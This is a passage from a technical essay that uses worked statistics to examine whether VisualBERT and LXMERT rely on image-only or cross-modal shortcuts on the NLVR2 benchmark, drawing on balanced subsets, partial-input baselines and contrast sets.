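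In the table, LXMERT's lead over VisualBERT is 7.5 points on the full development set, 8.0 on the balanced subset and 7.3 on the unbalanced one. On the public test set the lead is 7.4 points on both subsets, and on the hidden test set it is 9.3 on the balanced subset and 8.3 on the unbalanced one. If LXMERT had overtaken VisualBERT by learning the image cue better, its lead should have been smaller on the balanced subsets, but it was as large or larger. Any difference in difficulty between the subsets matters less in this comparison, since both models answered the same examples. The result supports Suhr and Artzi's conclusion that the reported gains were real, and it is probably the safest inference from the table apart from the 50% argument.

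### Gaps and chance

A few thousand examples are not many for measuring a gap of two or three points. Suhr and Artzi don't give standard errors, but one can estimate them from the accuracies and the sizes of the subsets. If the model's successes were independent from one example to the next, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{B(1-B)}{n_B} + \frac{U(1-U)}{n_U}}$$

For VisualBERT on the development set, this is

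$$\sqrt{\frac{0.660 \times 0.340}{2{,}300} + \frac{0.691 \times 0.309}{3{,}562}} \approx 0.0126$$

or 1.26 points, so the gap of 3.1 is about 2.5 standard errors. For LXMERT, the standard error is 1.16 points and the gap of 2.4 is about 2.1 standard errors. If there were no true gap, chance would produce one at least this large, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time for VisualBERT and 4% for LXMERT. The usual 95% margins are wide, at roughly 0.6 to 5.6 points for VisualBERT and 0.1 to 4.7 for LXMERT.

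Comparing the balanced subset with the full set would have hidden this loss of accuracy. After allowing for the overlap between the two sets, VisualBERT's drop of 1.4 points is only about 1.7 standard errors and LXMERT's drop of 0.9 points is about 1.2, so most people would dismiss both.

Suhr and Artzi do not report how large the subsets of the two test sets are. The test sets are almost the same size as the development set and come from the same collection procedure, so it seems reasonable to assume similar subsets. The gaps then compare as follows:

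| Evaluation set | VisualBERT gap | In standard errors | LXMERT gap | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Public test | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Hidden test | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average of the three | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The three results for each model are compatible with a single underlying gap. If the true gap were the same on all three sets, the results would differ this much by chance about 39% of the time for VisualBERT and 14% for LXMERT. The average is therefore a better guide than any one set, and it suggests a gap of around two points for both models. The hidden test set alone is not enough to conclude that the gap isn't real, even though nobody outside the dataset's team had its labels in 2019.

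The two models' results should not count as independent evidence, because both models answered the same examples. If the balanced examples in one set happen to be unusually hard, both models will do worse on them. The retrained LXMERT's gap of 2.1 points isn't independent either, since it comes from the same public test set. Shevchenko and colleagues do add evidence that the gap on these examples isn't peculiar to one training run of LXMERT.

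The standard errors above are probably too small as well, because the examples are not independent. Each set of eight photographs gives up to eight examples, made from four image pairs and two sentences. If a model can't recognise the animal in those photographs, it may fail on many of the eight examples. When successes within groups of $m$ examples have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With $m = 8$ and, for illustration, a modest correlation of 0.05, standard errors grow by about 16%. The development gaps then fall to about 2.1 standard errors for VisualBERT and 1.8 for LXMERT, and the three-set averages to 2.7 and 2.2. The correction could also be smaller, because some sets contribute examples to both subsets and their shared difficulty partly cancels. Measuring the real correlation would require the models' individual answers.

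Scores also vary between training runs. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* reports a standard deviation of about 0.3 points across fine-tuning runs that differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. When the researchers repeated the pretraining ten times instead, scores varied by more than a point on several tasks, and LXMERT's varied the most. Shevchenko and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.56 points for their LXMERT on NLVR2, though over only three runs.

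Suhr and Artzi's full-set scores match the published ones, so they presumably scored one run of each model. If a new run changed answers on scattered examples, a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the full set would correspond to about 0.7 points on the gap, because the subsets are smaller and the gap combines the noise of two scores. Retraining VisualBERT could therefore easily turn a gap of 3.1 into one of 2.4 or 3.8 without changing how much it relies on the photographs. The standard errors above already include this kind of variation. Because of it, the differences between the two models' gaps, which are never more than a point, don't show which model relies more on the photographs.

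Runs that never learn are a smaller worry. Ma and Narayanan fitted a curve for how many examples LXMERT needs to start learning. If that curve still holds when extended to the full training set of 86,373 examples, only about one run in 10,000 would stay at chance accuracy.

### Differences in difficulty

Even a gap that is certainly not due to chance need not come from an image cue. The subsets contain different sentences and different photographs, and one of them may simply be easier. The published scores make it possible to check this indirectly, by working out how the models did on the pairs that occur once. For VisualBERT on the development set,

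$$S = \frac{6{,}982 \times 0.674 - 2{,}300 \times 0.660 - 3{,}562 \times 0.691}{1{,}120} \approx 0.649$$

The same sum for LXMERT gives about 72.0%. (Since the published figures are rounded to a tenth of a point, both results could be off by about half a point.)

| Group in the development set | Examples | VisualBERT | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair occurs twice, same label | 3,562 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
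| Pair occurs twice, different labels | 2,300 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| Pair occurs once | 1,120 | about 64.9 | about 72.0 |

Both models did worst on the pairs that occur once, and an image cue can't explain that. If photographs make one label more likely, a model that uses this cue should gain some accuracy on pairs with a single label, just as it does on average over the repeated pairs. Its score on the single-label pairs should fall between its scores on the balanced and unbalanced subsets. With the development set's mix of balanced and unbalanced examples, that would be about 67.9% for VisualBERT and 75.5% for LXMERT. The actual scores are lower by about 3.0 and 3.5 points, or roughly two standard errors.

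The hidden test set shows the same pattern, which is visible even without knowing the sizes of the subsets. LXMERT scored 76.6% and 76.5% on the two subsets but only 76.2% overall, so it must have scored lower on the remaining examples. VisualBERT's scores of 67.3% and 68.2%, against 67.3% overall, suggest the same.

So the groups probably differ in difficulty by about three points for reasons unrelated to any image-only cue. The gap between the balanced and unbalanced subsets is no larger than this difference.

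This may be because of how the dataset was built. Nearly every image pair originally had two sentences, so a pair that appears only once has usually lost its other example in validation. If people disagreed about the removed sentence, the photographs may well be hard to make out, which would make the remaining sentence harder than average too.

A similar argument could explain why the unbalanced examples are the easiest. Pairs tend to receive the same label twice when both writers divided the four pairs in the same way, which is more likely when the pairs differ obviously. A sentence about an obvious difference should also be easier to check. Suhr and Artzi print some of the sentences for training pairs that kept receiving the same label. Five of these are about penguins, and all five mention two penguins, usually adding only that they are close together or in the left-hand image. When no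 difference is obvious, writers have to look harder, and they are more likely to divide the pairs differently and describe subtler details.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the balanced subset is harder. One could check whether people also make more mistakes on it, or whether its sentences are longer and contain more counting and comparison. Until then, the gap could reflect a slight reliance on the photographs, a slight difference in difficulty, or both. If the balanced examples were easier, they could hide a real reliance on the cue, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

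### How many right answers the cue could explain

Suppose the whole gap comes from an image cue. The gap, $q(c - \tfrac12)$, depends on both how often a model follows the cue and how often the cue is right, so the gap alone doesn't determine either. If the cue were always right on the unbalanced examples where VisualBERT used it, VisualBERT would have followed it on about 6% of examples to produce a gap of 3.1 points. If the cue were right 68% of the time, that share would be about 17%. For LXMERT's gap of 2.4 points, the corresponding shares are about 5% and 13%.

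The number of right answers that the cue is worth depends much less on such guesses. Imagine a rule that uses the same cue on the same examples as VisualBERT does, and tosses a coin on all the others. It would score 50% on the balanced subset and 53.1% on the unbalanced one. Unbalanced examples make up about 61% of those with repeated pairs, so the rule's overall accuracy would be

$$50\% + 0.61 \times 3.1\% \approx 51.9\%$$

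assuming that the cue works equally well for pairs that occur once. Compared with guessing, the cue would therefore be worth about 1.9 of VisualBERT's 67.4 points, and by the same sum about 1.5 of LXMERT's 74.9. At the upper end of the 95% margins, the figures rise to 3.4 and 2.8.

These amounts are also about what models trained only on the photographs have achieved. The 2018 image-only classifier scored 51.6% on the development set, and Madaan and colleagues obtained 52.05% with the newer model FIBER. Some of the margin above 50% comes from the slight excess of true labels, which any model can exploit by answering "true" more often. Still, the image-only results are consistent with a cue strong enough to produce the whole gap, though not with one much stronger. A cue that VisualBERT could use to gain ten points on the unbalanced subset would also let an image-only model reach about 56%,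 and nobody has reported a score close to that.

The results therefore support Suhr and Artzi's claim that the models "largely" do not take advantage of the bias, since both keep almost all of their accuracy when the photographs alone can't help them. The evidence does not show that they ignore the bias entirely, because the average gap over the three sets is more than two standard errors for each model, even after allowing for examples that are not independent.

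Shevchenko and colleagues come closer to the stronger claim. They say that a drop from the full test set to the balanced subset would indicate that a model exploits biases, and they conclude that neither their retrained LXMERT nor their modified versions rely on biases to an undesirable degree. Their LXMERT did drop by 0.97 points, about as much as the original models did on the development set. Whether that is "undesirable" is a matter of judgement, and by the arithmetic above, exploiting bias can't add much to the model's accuracy. But a rule that treats any drop as a sign of bias would have flagged this LXMERT, so ignoring small drops requires a stated threshold.

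They also could not reproduce LXMERT's published score, and their version scored about three points lower overall. They used the settings recommended in the released code, which call for 12 rounds of pretraining, while the original paper describes 20. The gap is similar in the weaker and stronger models, so there is no sign here that the better-trained version got its extra points from the photographs.

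### Newer models

Researchers have rarely scored later models on the two subsets, although the data are easy to get. Suhr and Artzi added the subsets to the official release and proposed that everyone report results on them. Hugging Face's copy of NLVR2 also keeps them in separate "balanced" and "unbalanced" folders. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* mentions them as a way to monitor visual bias.

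Most comparisons use overall accuracy. OpenCodePapers' *visual reasoning on nlvr2 dev*, a leaderboard for the development set, ranks BEiT-3 (2022) first at 91.51% and the large version of X²-VLM (2022) second at 88.7%. It gives no subset scores for either. *MIA-DPO* (2024), a paper on training models to handle several images at once, lists all 6,967 public test examples as its NLVR2 benchmark.

A high overall score limits how often a model can ignore the sentence. Each time a model gives the same answer to both sentences about a balanced pair, it makes exactly one mistake. If BEiT-3's errors on the development set are spread evenly, about 195 of them fall in the balanced subset, so it gave the same answer twice on at most 195 of the 1,150 pairs, or 17%. For VisualBERT, which made about 782 mistakes there, the limit is 68%.

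That still doesn't show that BEiT-3 has a smaller gap than the 2019 models. Its overall accuracy of 91.5% would be consistent with 90% on the balanced subset and 93% on the unbalanced one, a gap about the same as VisualBERT's.

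## What shortcuts does a balanced subset leave open?

A balanced subset leaves open any shortcut that uses the sentence and the photographs together. A rule that ignores the sentence scores 50% on such a subset, but a rule that looks for the objects the sentence names, or compares their approximate numbers, can score much higher. The crudest of these rules do badly on NLVR2, so they can't explain the scores of VisualBERT and LXMERT. More refined rules might explain a good part of those scores.

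### From steady accuracy to reasoning

It is tempting to conclude from the subset scores that the two models reason about what the photographs show. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. On the balanced subset, a rule that uses only the photographs is right exactly half of the time.
2. VisualBERT and LXMERT are right on 66% to 77% of these examples, about as often as on the full evaluation sets.
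3. So their accuracy does not come mainly from the photographs alone.
4. It does not come from the sentence alone either, so the models combine the two.
5. A model that combines the two is working out whether the sentence is true of the photographs.

Suhr and Artzi argue only up to step 3, since their claim is about visual bias. Step 4 also holds, but it needs a separate argument. Step 5 does not follow.

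For step 4, take a set of four image pairs with two sentences. Suppose the first writer chose pairs A and B, and the second chose A and C:

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C | Pair D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | true | true | false | false |
| Second sentence | true | false | true | false |

Pairs B and C have both labels, so they enter the balanced subset. There, each sentence is true of one pair and false of the other, and a rule that uses only the sentence is right half of the time. The same holds for other choices. Both writers choose two pairs, so the number that only the first writer chose always equals the number that only the second chose. (Validation removes some examples and disturbs this balance a little.)

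A model could also score the sentence and the photographs separately, add the two scores and answer "true" when the total is positive. To get all four balanced examples right, with $f$ as the sentence score and $g$ as the image score, it would need

$$f(s_1)+g(B)>0,\quad f(s_2)+g(C)>0,\quad f(s_1)+g(C)<0,\quad f(s_2)+g(B)<0$$

This is impossible, because the first two sums and the last two have the same total. Such a model gets at most three of the four right, so its accuracy on the balanced subset can't exceed about 75%. LXMERT scores between 73.1% and 76.6% there, so this limit alone doesn't show whether LXMERT is such a model. In practice, separate scores do far worse. Combining separate FIBER models, which amounts to adding scores on a logarithmic scale, reached only 54.31%.

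Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested LXMERT on VQA 2.0 and GQA, two datasets of questions about images. They ran the trained model on every combination of question and image in a sample, including mismatched ones. They then averaged the scores of each question over all images, and of each image over all questions, to compute the closest approximation of LXMERT that scores the two inputs separately. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, so LXMERT combines question and image on those datasets. It very likely does something similar on NLVR2, which they did not test.

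A model can combine the sentence and the images and still rely on a shortcut. The balanced subset guarantees that $P(\text{true} \mid x) = \tfrac12$ for every image pair $x$. Let $m(s,x)$ be a rough measure of how well the sentence $s$ fits the pair, such as the share of its nouns that an object detector finds in the photographs. The balancing does not guarantee that $P(\text{true} \mid m(s,x)) = \tfrac12$. If $m$ tends to be higher when the sentence is true, a model can beat 50% on the subset by computing only $m$.

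### Twice as many dogs

One NLVR2 sentence begins "The left image contains twice the number of dogs as the right image" and adds that at least two dogs are standing. Leaving the standing dogs aside, suppose the four image pairs in the writing task had these (invented) numbers of dogs:

| Dogs on the left and right | Right answer | Rule: "true" if both photographs show a dog | Rule: "true" if there are more dogs on the left |
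|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | true | true | true |
| 4 and 2 | true | true | true |
| 1 and 3 | false | true | false |
| 3 and 2 | false | true | true |

The rule that checks only for dogs gets two of the four right, no better than guessing. It would do better if some of the false pairs had a photograph without a dog, but this should be rare, because Suhr and colleagues had workers remove photographs that didn't show the animal or object in question.

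The rule that compares rough counts gets three right. It never fails when the sentence is true, since twice as many is always more. It fails only when the left photograph has more dogs but not exactly double. If each photograph had between one and four dogs, with all combinations equally likely, this would happen in 4 of the 14 combinations that make the sentence false. With two true and two false pairs per sentence, the rule's expected accuracy would be

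$$\tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{14}\right) \approx 86\%$$

That is well above LXMERT's score on NLVR2, for a rule that can't tell "twice as many" from "more".

The balanced subset would not expose a model that compares rough counts. Suppose another writer gave the pair with two dogs and one dog a false description, such as "There are more dogs on the right". The model would correctly answer "true" to the first sentence and "false" to this one. Consistency is a better test here because it requires the model to get both false pairs right. On the same assumptions, the model would do so for about $(10/14)^2 \approx 51\%$ of such sentences.

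Few NLVR2 sentences compare the two photographs as this one does. Of 200 development sentences that Suhr and colleagues examined, 6% required such a comparison, while 39.5% stated something that had to hold for the pair as a whole. A model might judge many of the latter correctly just by checking whether the right things appear in the photographs.

### How far crude matching gets on NLVR2

Checking whether the named objects are present is enough to answer correctly when a writer mentions something that appears only in the chosen pairs. Suhr and colleagues found that 13 of 100 development sentences broke their writing guidelines, most often in this way. For example, one sentence describes at least two golf balls near a hole with a flagpole in it. If a pair shows neither a hole nor a flagpole, the answer is obviously "false".

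They add that a model must still reason to answer "true" for the other pairs, because such sentences usually contain further conditions. This holds for a model that must be certain of its answer. But if the objects appear only in the chosen pairs, a rule that answers "true" whenever it finds them gets all four examples right without counting the golf balls.

The 13% figure allows a rough estimate of what this rule could score. If it were right on every example of those sentences and half of the time on the rest, its accuracy would be

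$$0.13 + 0.87 \times 0.5 = 56.5\%$$

Because the sample has only 100 sentences, the true share could easily be from 6% to 20%. The rule's accuracy would then be between 53% and 60%, well below both models' scores.

A real baseline from 2018, Suhr and colleagues' MaxEnt (maximum entropy) classifier, did about as badly. It took every phrase of two to six words in the sentence that contained a number, paired it with each kind of object that a detector had found in the photographs, and compared the number with the detector's count. It scored 54.1% on the development set, and 54.8% and 53.5% on the two test sets. It was the best system in the original comparison, ahead of several neural networks designed for visual reasoning.

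The MaxEnt result is strong evidence against crude count matching, but weak evidence against matching in general. The classifier got 89.4% of the training examples right, so it had mostly memorised combinations of phrases and objects that didn't carry over to new sentences. Its detector was trained on COCO's 80 categories, which do not include gorillas, the most common subject in NLVR2. VisualBERT and LXMERT use much richer descriptions of each image region. Their pretraining also rewards matching directly, since a model can often identify a caption from another image by checking whether it mentions things missing from this one.

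A finer rule for the acorn sentence could check for brown acorns and green leaves and ignore "exactly two" and the position of the caps. Writers look for something that two pairs share and the others lack, so a rule that checks colours, settings and activities as well as objects might often find the difference. Nobody appears to have built such a rule for NLVR2 and scored it on the balanced subset, so how often it would work is unknown.

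Suhr and Artzi also recommend testing models on the original NLVR, whose computer-drawn images prevent models from succeeding just by checking which objects are present. They warn, however, that it may be hard for models pretrained on natural photographs, so a low score could be due to unfamiliar images as much as a lack of reasoning.

### Shortcuts that need both inputs

The image-only baseline belongs to a wider family called partial-input baselines, which are models trained and tested on one part of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that such a baseline can fail completely on a dataset that is trivial to cheat on. They used SNLI, a text dataset in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They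 then added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis:

| Label | Code words (premise + hypothesis) |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A+B, C+D, E+F |
| Contradiction | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neutral | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither the premise's code word nor the hypothesis's predicts the label by itself. Together they always determine it, so a model can ignore the actual sentences. The balanced subset would have the same weakness, because when a cue is split between the sentence and the photographs, neither is informative alone.

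Feng and colleagues also found a natural example in SNLI. A BERT model that received only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the examples it had got wrong without that word. For example, given "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the model correctly answered "contradiction". In the training data, children near cameras are usually smiling.

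*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) searched systematically for such rules in VQA v2, a dataset of questions about images. The dataset's makers had tried to weaken language bias by giving each question a second image with a different answer. The search found about 1.12 million simple rules, around 90% of which combined words in the question with objects in the image. For instance, if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer "tennis" is right for 98% of the 667 matching training examples. This rule fails when the question is about a soccer field in the background.

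Dancette and colleagues then collected 63,298 validation examples for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. ViLBERT, a 2019 two-stream model like LXMERT, had an accuracy of 39.24% on these examples, compared with 67.77% on the whole validation set. The paper does not report scores for VisualBERT or LXMERT. Shortcuts probably don't explain all of the drop in ViLBERT's accuracy, because the selection removes many examples with common answers such as "yes" and "no", and the remaining ones may be harder for any model.

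ViLBERT's errors are stronger evidence of shortcuts. One rule answers "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image shows a skateboard. ViLBERT gave the same answer as the rule on all 31 matching validation examples, including the four where that answer was wrong. A model that received only the question never agreed with the rule. Dancette and colleagues chose this rule because it agreed closely with the models, so it illustrates a cross-modal shortcut in a model similar to LXMERT but doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

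In multiple-choice tests, the right option may resemble the question or image more than the others do. *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counted shared words and short phrases in VCR, a test of commonsense questions about images. The right option had the largest overlap with the question in 66.29% of cases, while a wrong option did in 29.16%. For overlap with the names of objects in the image, the figures were 42.75% and 40.23%, so most of this bias is in the text. NLVR2 has no answer options, but one could similarly check whether the detector finds more of a sentence's nouns in image pairs where the sentence is true than in pairs where it is false.

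### Why balancing can't remove every shortcut

NLVR2 could be balanced further to try to remove every remaining shortcut. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) sets a demanding standard for this kind of balancing. It argues that no single input feature should carry information about the label in a test of language understanding. For a true-or-false task, $P(\text{true} \mid x_i)$ should be one half for every feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a particular word.

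They also explain why ordinary data collection misses this standard. Suppose a feature occurs equally often with both labels, but people reject a fraction $r$ of the false examples that contain it and draw new ones. For every true example they keep, they keep $1-r$ false ones, so

$$P(\text{true} \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, this is 52.6%. Collecting more data the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%, and only makes the bias easier to detect. With about 1,400 examples that have the feature, the expected excess would be two standard errors. Language models pick up such tendencies. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as input, words strongly associated with a label raised its probability by 8 to 15 points more than weakly associated words did. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

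The balanced subset comes close to meeting this standard. Every feature of an image pair occurs equally often with both labels, and every word occurs almost equally often with both. Features that combine words and images can still predict the label, such as "the sentence mentions acorns and the photographs show acorns".

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show why this is hard to avoid. Their toy sentiment dataset has four training examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so single words don't predict the label. But a model can memorise the four word pairs without learning what "not" means, and will then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the word pairs as well would mean repeating each phrase with the opposite label, leaving nothing to learn.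 In NLVR2, too, whether a sentence is true depends on how its words and the photographs fit together, so balancing every combination of the two would remove the information needed for the task along with the shortcuts.

They also argue that such balancing is undesirable because people rely on default assumptions all the time. For example, the link between cameras and smiling children may be a quirk of SNLI, but it is also a reasonable assumption about the world.

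Other researchers object to treating every correlation as equally suspect. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates whether a feature predicts the label from whether changing the feature would change the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label depends on but that don't determine it alone. Having more dogs on the left is of the second kind, since the sentence about twice as many dogs can't be true without it. A model that has learned this rule has learned part of the task, unlike a model that answers "true" whenever it sees snow.

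### Do models take the shortcuts they could take?

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models rely on the shortcuts in SNLI and a related dataset. They chose examples that a simple model could solve, in most cases from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the context by hand to change the right answer. For a hypothesis about a little girl riding her ox in a desert, they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment.

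The language model RoBERTa, trained on the full inputs, scored 75% to 90% on most groups of the 600 edited examples, but only 42% on those whose label changed from neutral to entailment. A simpler model that sees the words of both sentences, with little regard for their order, scored 16% on the SNLI examples, so easy word matching doesn't explain RoBERTa's success. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models can learn to use the context even when the training data would let them ignore it. They call this necessary for real inference but don't claim it is sufficient.

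Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues ran an automatic version of such a test on ten datasets, including NLVR2, in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). In examples that a model had answered "true", they replaced either the photographs or the sentence with those of a random other example, and counted how often the answer changed to "false". Whichever part they replaced, the vision-language model BLIP (2022) changed its answer about 96% of the time, and ViLT (2021) about 93%. In a hand check of 50 swapped examples, the answer should have changed in 96%, so both rates are close to the best one could expect.

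So these two models clearly don't answer from one input alone. But a rule that checks whether the named objects appear in the photographs would also pass this test, since a sentence about dogs rarely ends up with another pair of dog photographs. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for text, where a model that relies on shared words could get a nearly perfect score.

Across their datasets, the strength of a partial-input baseline poorly predicted how full models behaved. Models trained on MNLI, a text dataset with a strong language bias, were often unaffected by a swapped premise, whereas reading comprehension models were nearly always affected by a swapped passage, despite an even stronger bias in their data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models used to find errors in AI agents' records, repeats that a successful partial-input baseline proves only that a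 cue exists. To test whether a model follows a cue, the study moves the cue and leaves the error where it is.

### What "reasoning" could mean in a test

A model reasons in the weakest sense if its answer depends on the sentence and the photographs together. The balanced subset is a good test of this, and both VisualBERT and LXMERT pass it.

*How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (2021) defines reasoning more strictly, as "algebraically manipulating words and visual objects to answer a new question". The balanced subset tests this only in part. Its photographs are new to the model, but they show the same 124 kinds of things as the training data, and the same pool of writers wrote its sentences. The study also reports that models given perfect descriptions of the objects in an image rely much less on biases than models that depend on a detector. Some shortcuts may therefore be a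 response to detection errors. If a detector often misses a dog, checking for "more on the left" is more reliable than checking for "exactly double", even for a model that could do the arithmetic.

Reasoning can also mean a process, such as counting the dogs on each side and comparing the totals. An accuracy score cannot establish that a model follows such a process. *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that displays a model's attention, on the working hypothesis that reasoning steps are visible there. For LXMERT on NLVR2, one would also have to examine the two vectors it uses to compare the photographs.

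A more practical definition is that a model's answer should change when the truth changes, and otherwise stay the same. The balanced subset tests this only loosely, because the two sentences about an image pair usually differ in many ways, and a shallow rule could use any of those differences. A shallow rule is much less likely to get a smaller change right by accident. If the left photograph shows three dogs and the right shows two, adding one dog on the left makes the sentence "there are twice as many dogs on the left" true, but a rule that checks only whether there are more dogs on the left gives the same answer before and after.

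## Do the models stay right when the sentence or the images change slightly?

LXMERT often fails after small changes to an NLVR2 example. It scored 76.4% on original test examples and 61.1% on edited versions, and it got an original and all its edited versions right only 30.1% of the time. In a separate comparison of five models, VisualBERT fell to about LXMERT's level on the same edits. Both models also did poorly on tests with nearly identical captions, but those results partly reflect how the tests score a model's output.

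### Editing NLVR2 examples

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to examples from ten datasets, including NLVR2, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In the sentence about twice as many dogs, for example, they suggest changing "twice" to "three times", or replacing one photograph with a picture of a different number of dogs. A contrast set is a test example together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. One of their sets starts from a true sentence about two chow dogs of similar colour and pose that are face to face in one image:

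| Edit | Right answer | Rule: "true" if a photograph shows the named animal |
|---|---|---|
| None | true | true |
| "chow dogs" becomes "cats" | false | false |
| "Two" becomes "Three" | false | true |
| "similarly-colored" becomes "differently-colored" | false | true |
| New photographs, same sentence | false | depends on the photographs |

The rule in the last column survives the change to cats but not the changes to the number and the colours.

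Five annotators edited the NLVR2 examples. In the sentences, they changed quantifiers ("at least one" to "exactly one"), numbers, the things named, and their properties (a yellow dog to a green one). They replaced photographs with freely licensed pictures from the web that differed in one concrete respect. Editing a sentence took about thirty seconds, and replacing a photograph took about two minutes. The annotators did not see any model's answers while they worked, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses.

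Gardner and colleagues argue that ordinary test sets have systematic gaps because the dataset's writers rarely produce certain kinds of example. One such kind might be a near miss, such as a sentence that says one image has twice as many dogs as the other when the counts are three and two. If near misses are rare, a model can score well with a crude rule. Editing existing examples fills in the gaps around them.

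Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets on which a model is right on every example, including the original. With $N$ sets $C_1, \dots, C_N$, and $\hat y(x)$ as the model's answer to an example $x$ whose right answer is $y$,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \prod_{(x,y)\in C_i} \mathbf 1[\hat y(x)=y]$$

The product is 1 if all answers in the set are right and 0 if any is wrong. The rule of checking only for the named animal scores 0 for the chow dogs.

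### LXMERT's answers to the edited examples

Gardner and colleagues tested LXMERT on 994 edited examples in 479 sets. (Their appendix gives 983 examples, which makes no real difference.) The 76.4% for original examples matches neither of LXMERT's published test scores, 74.5% and 76.2%. It is exactly what LXMERT would get with 366 of the 479 originals right, so they probably measured it on those. The standard error of the 15.3-point drop would then be roughly

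$$\sqrt{\frac{0.764\times0.236}{479}+\frac{0.611\times0.389}{994}}\approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. The drop is about six times that, far too large to be due to chance.

The consistency needs a comparison before it means much. There are about $994/479 \approx 2.08$ edited versions per original. If LXMERT's errors fell independently at these two rates, it would be right on a whole set with a probability of

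$$0.764 \times 0.611^{2.08} \approx 0.27$$

This is an added calculation, not a published result. The actual figure of 30.1% has a standard error of about two points, so it is hardly higher than independence predicts. Sets also vary in size, which raises the predicted figure slightly. Whether LXMERT got the original right is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will also get the edited versions right.

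But LXMERT often changes its answer correctly when an example is edited, though not reliably. If every edit reversed the right answer, a model that always repeated its original answer would score only $100 - 76.4 = 23.6\%$ on the edited examples, whereas LXMERT scores 61.1%.

### Five models on the same edits

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* also used these contrast sets in its controlled comparison of five models. On the standard public test set, UNITER scored 72.9%, VL-BERT 72.6% and ViLBERT 72.4%, ahead of VisualBERT at 71.3% and LXMERT at 69.1%. On the edited examples, LXMERT again lost around 15 points, and the models that led on the standard test did about as well as LXMERT. The study concludes that those models exploited systematic gaps, and that all five would perform similarly on data unlike their training data.

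The vanished lead is weaker evidence than it looks. LXMERT drops from 69% to about 54%, so its margin over guessing shrinks from 19 points to 4. If every model kept the same share of its margin, a little over a fifth, UNITER's lead would shrink from 3.8 points to 0.8, and VisualBERT's from 2.2 to about 0.5. With 994 edited examples, the standard error of a single model's score is 1.6 points, so leads this small would be indistinguishable from noise. The researchers trained each model ten times, which averages out random variation from training but not from the choice of test examples.

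So the comparison can't show whether VisualBERT relied on gaps in the data more than LXMERT did. If the edited examples are a fair test, the large drop that both models share is the more important finding.

### Other explanations for the drop

The edited examples could be harder, or some could have wrong labels. Gardner and colleagues checked for this on four of their other datasets, but not on NLVR2. They had team members answer original and edited examples they had not written, and accuracy was only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited ones. People score about 96% on the original NLVR2 test sets, but Suhr and colleagues had removed disputed examples from those. Gardner and colleagues describe no such filter for the NLVR2 edits.

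Wrong labels alone are an unlikely explanation. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the edited examples had the wrong label, and LXMERT were otherwise as good on them as on the originals, its measured accuracy would be

$$0.764(1-\varepsilon) + 0.236\,\varepsilon = 0.764 - 0.528\,\varepsilon$$

For this to equal 61.1%, about 29% of the labels would have to be wrong.

The new photographs are a more serious concern because they came from separate searches for freely licensed images and may look different from NLVR2's deliberately busy pictures. LXMERT's only visual input is the output of its object detector, so unfamiliar framing or lighting could lower its accuracy even if it used no shortcut. Separate scores for edited sentences and edited photographs would help show whether this happened, but the paper does not give them.

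The edits may also have skewed the balance of true and false labels. It is much easier to make a true sentence false, for example by turning dogs into cats, than to make a false sentence true. In the printed chow-dog set, every edit goes from true to false. If most of the 994 edited examples are false and LXMERT tends to answer "true", it would lose accuracy for that reason alone. However, this tendency would have to be extreme to explain the whole drop. Even if every edited example were false, LXMERT would need 61.1% accuracy on false examples and about 92% on true ones to average 76.4% on an evenly divided set of originals. The paper doesn't give label counts, but the data are public, so anyone can check.

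Each of these could account for a few points, and together they could perhaps account for much of the 15, but they are unlikely to account for all of them. The contrast sets are therefore fairly good evidence that LXMERT's standard score depends partly on which examples NLVR2's writers happened to produce. This is compatible with its steady accuracy on the balanced subset, because these shortcuts can use the sentence and the photographs together.

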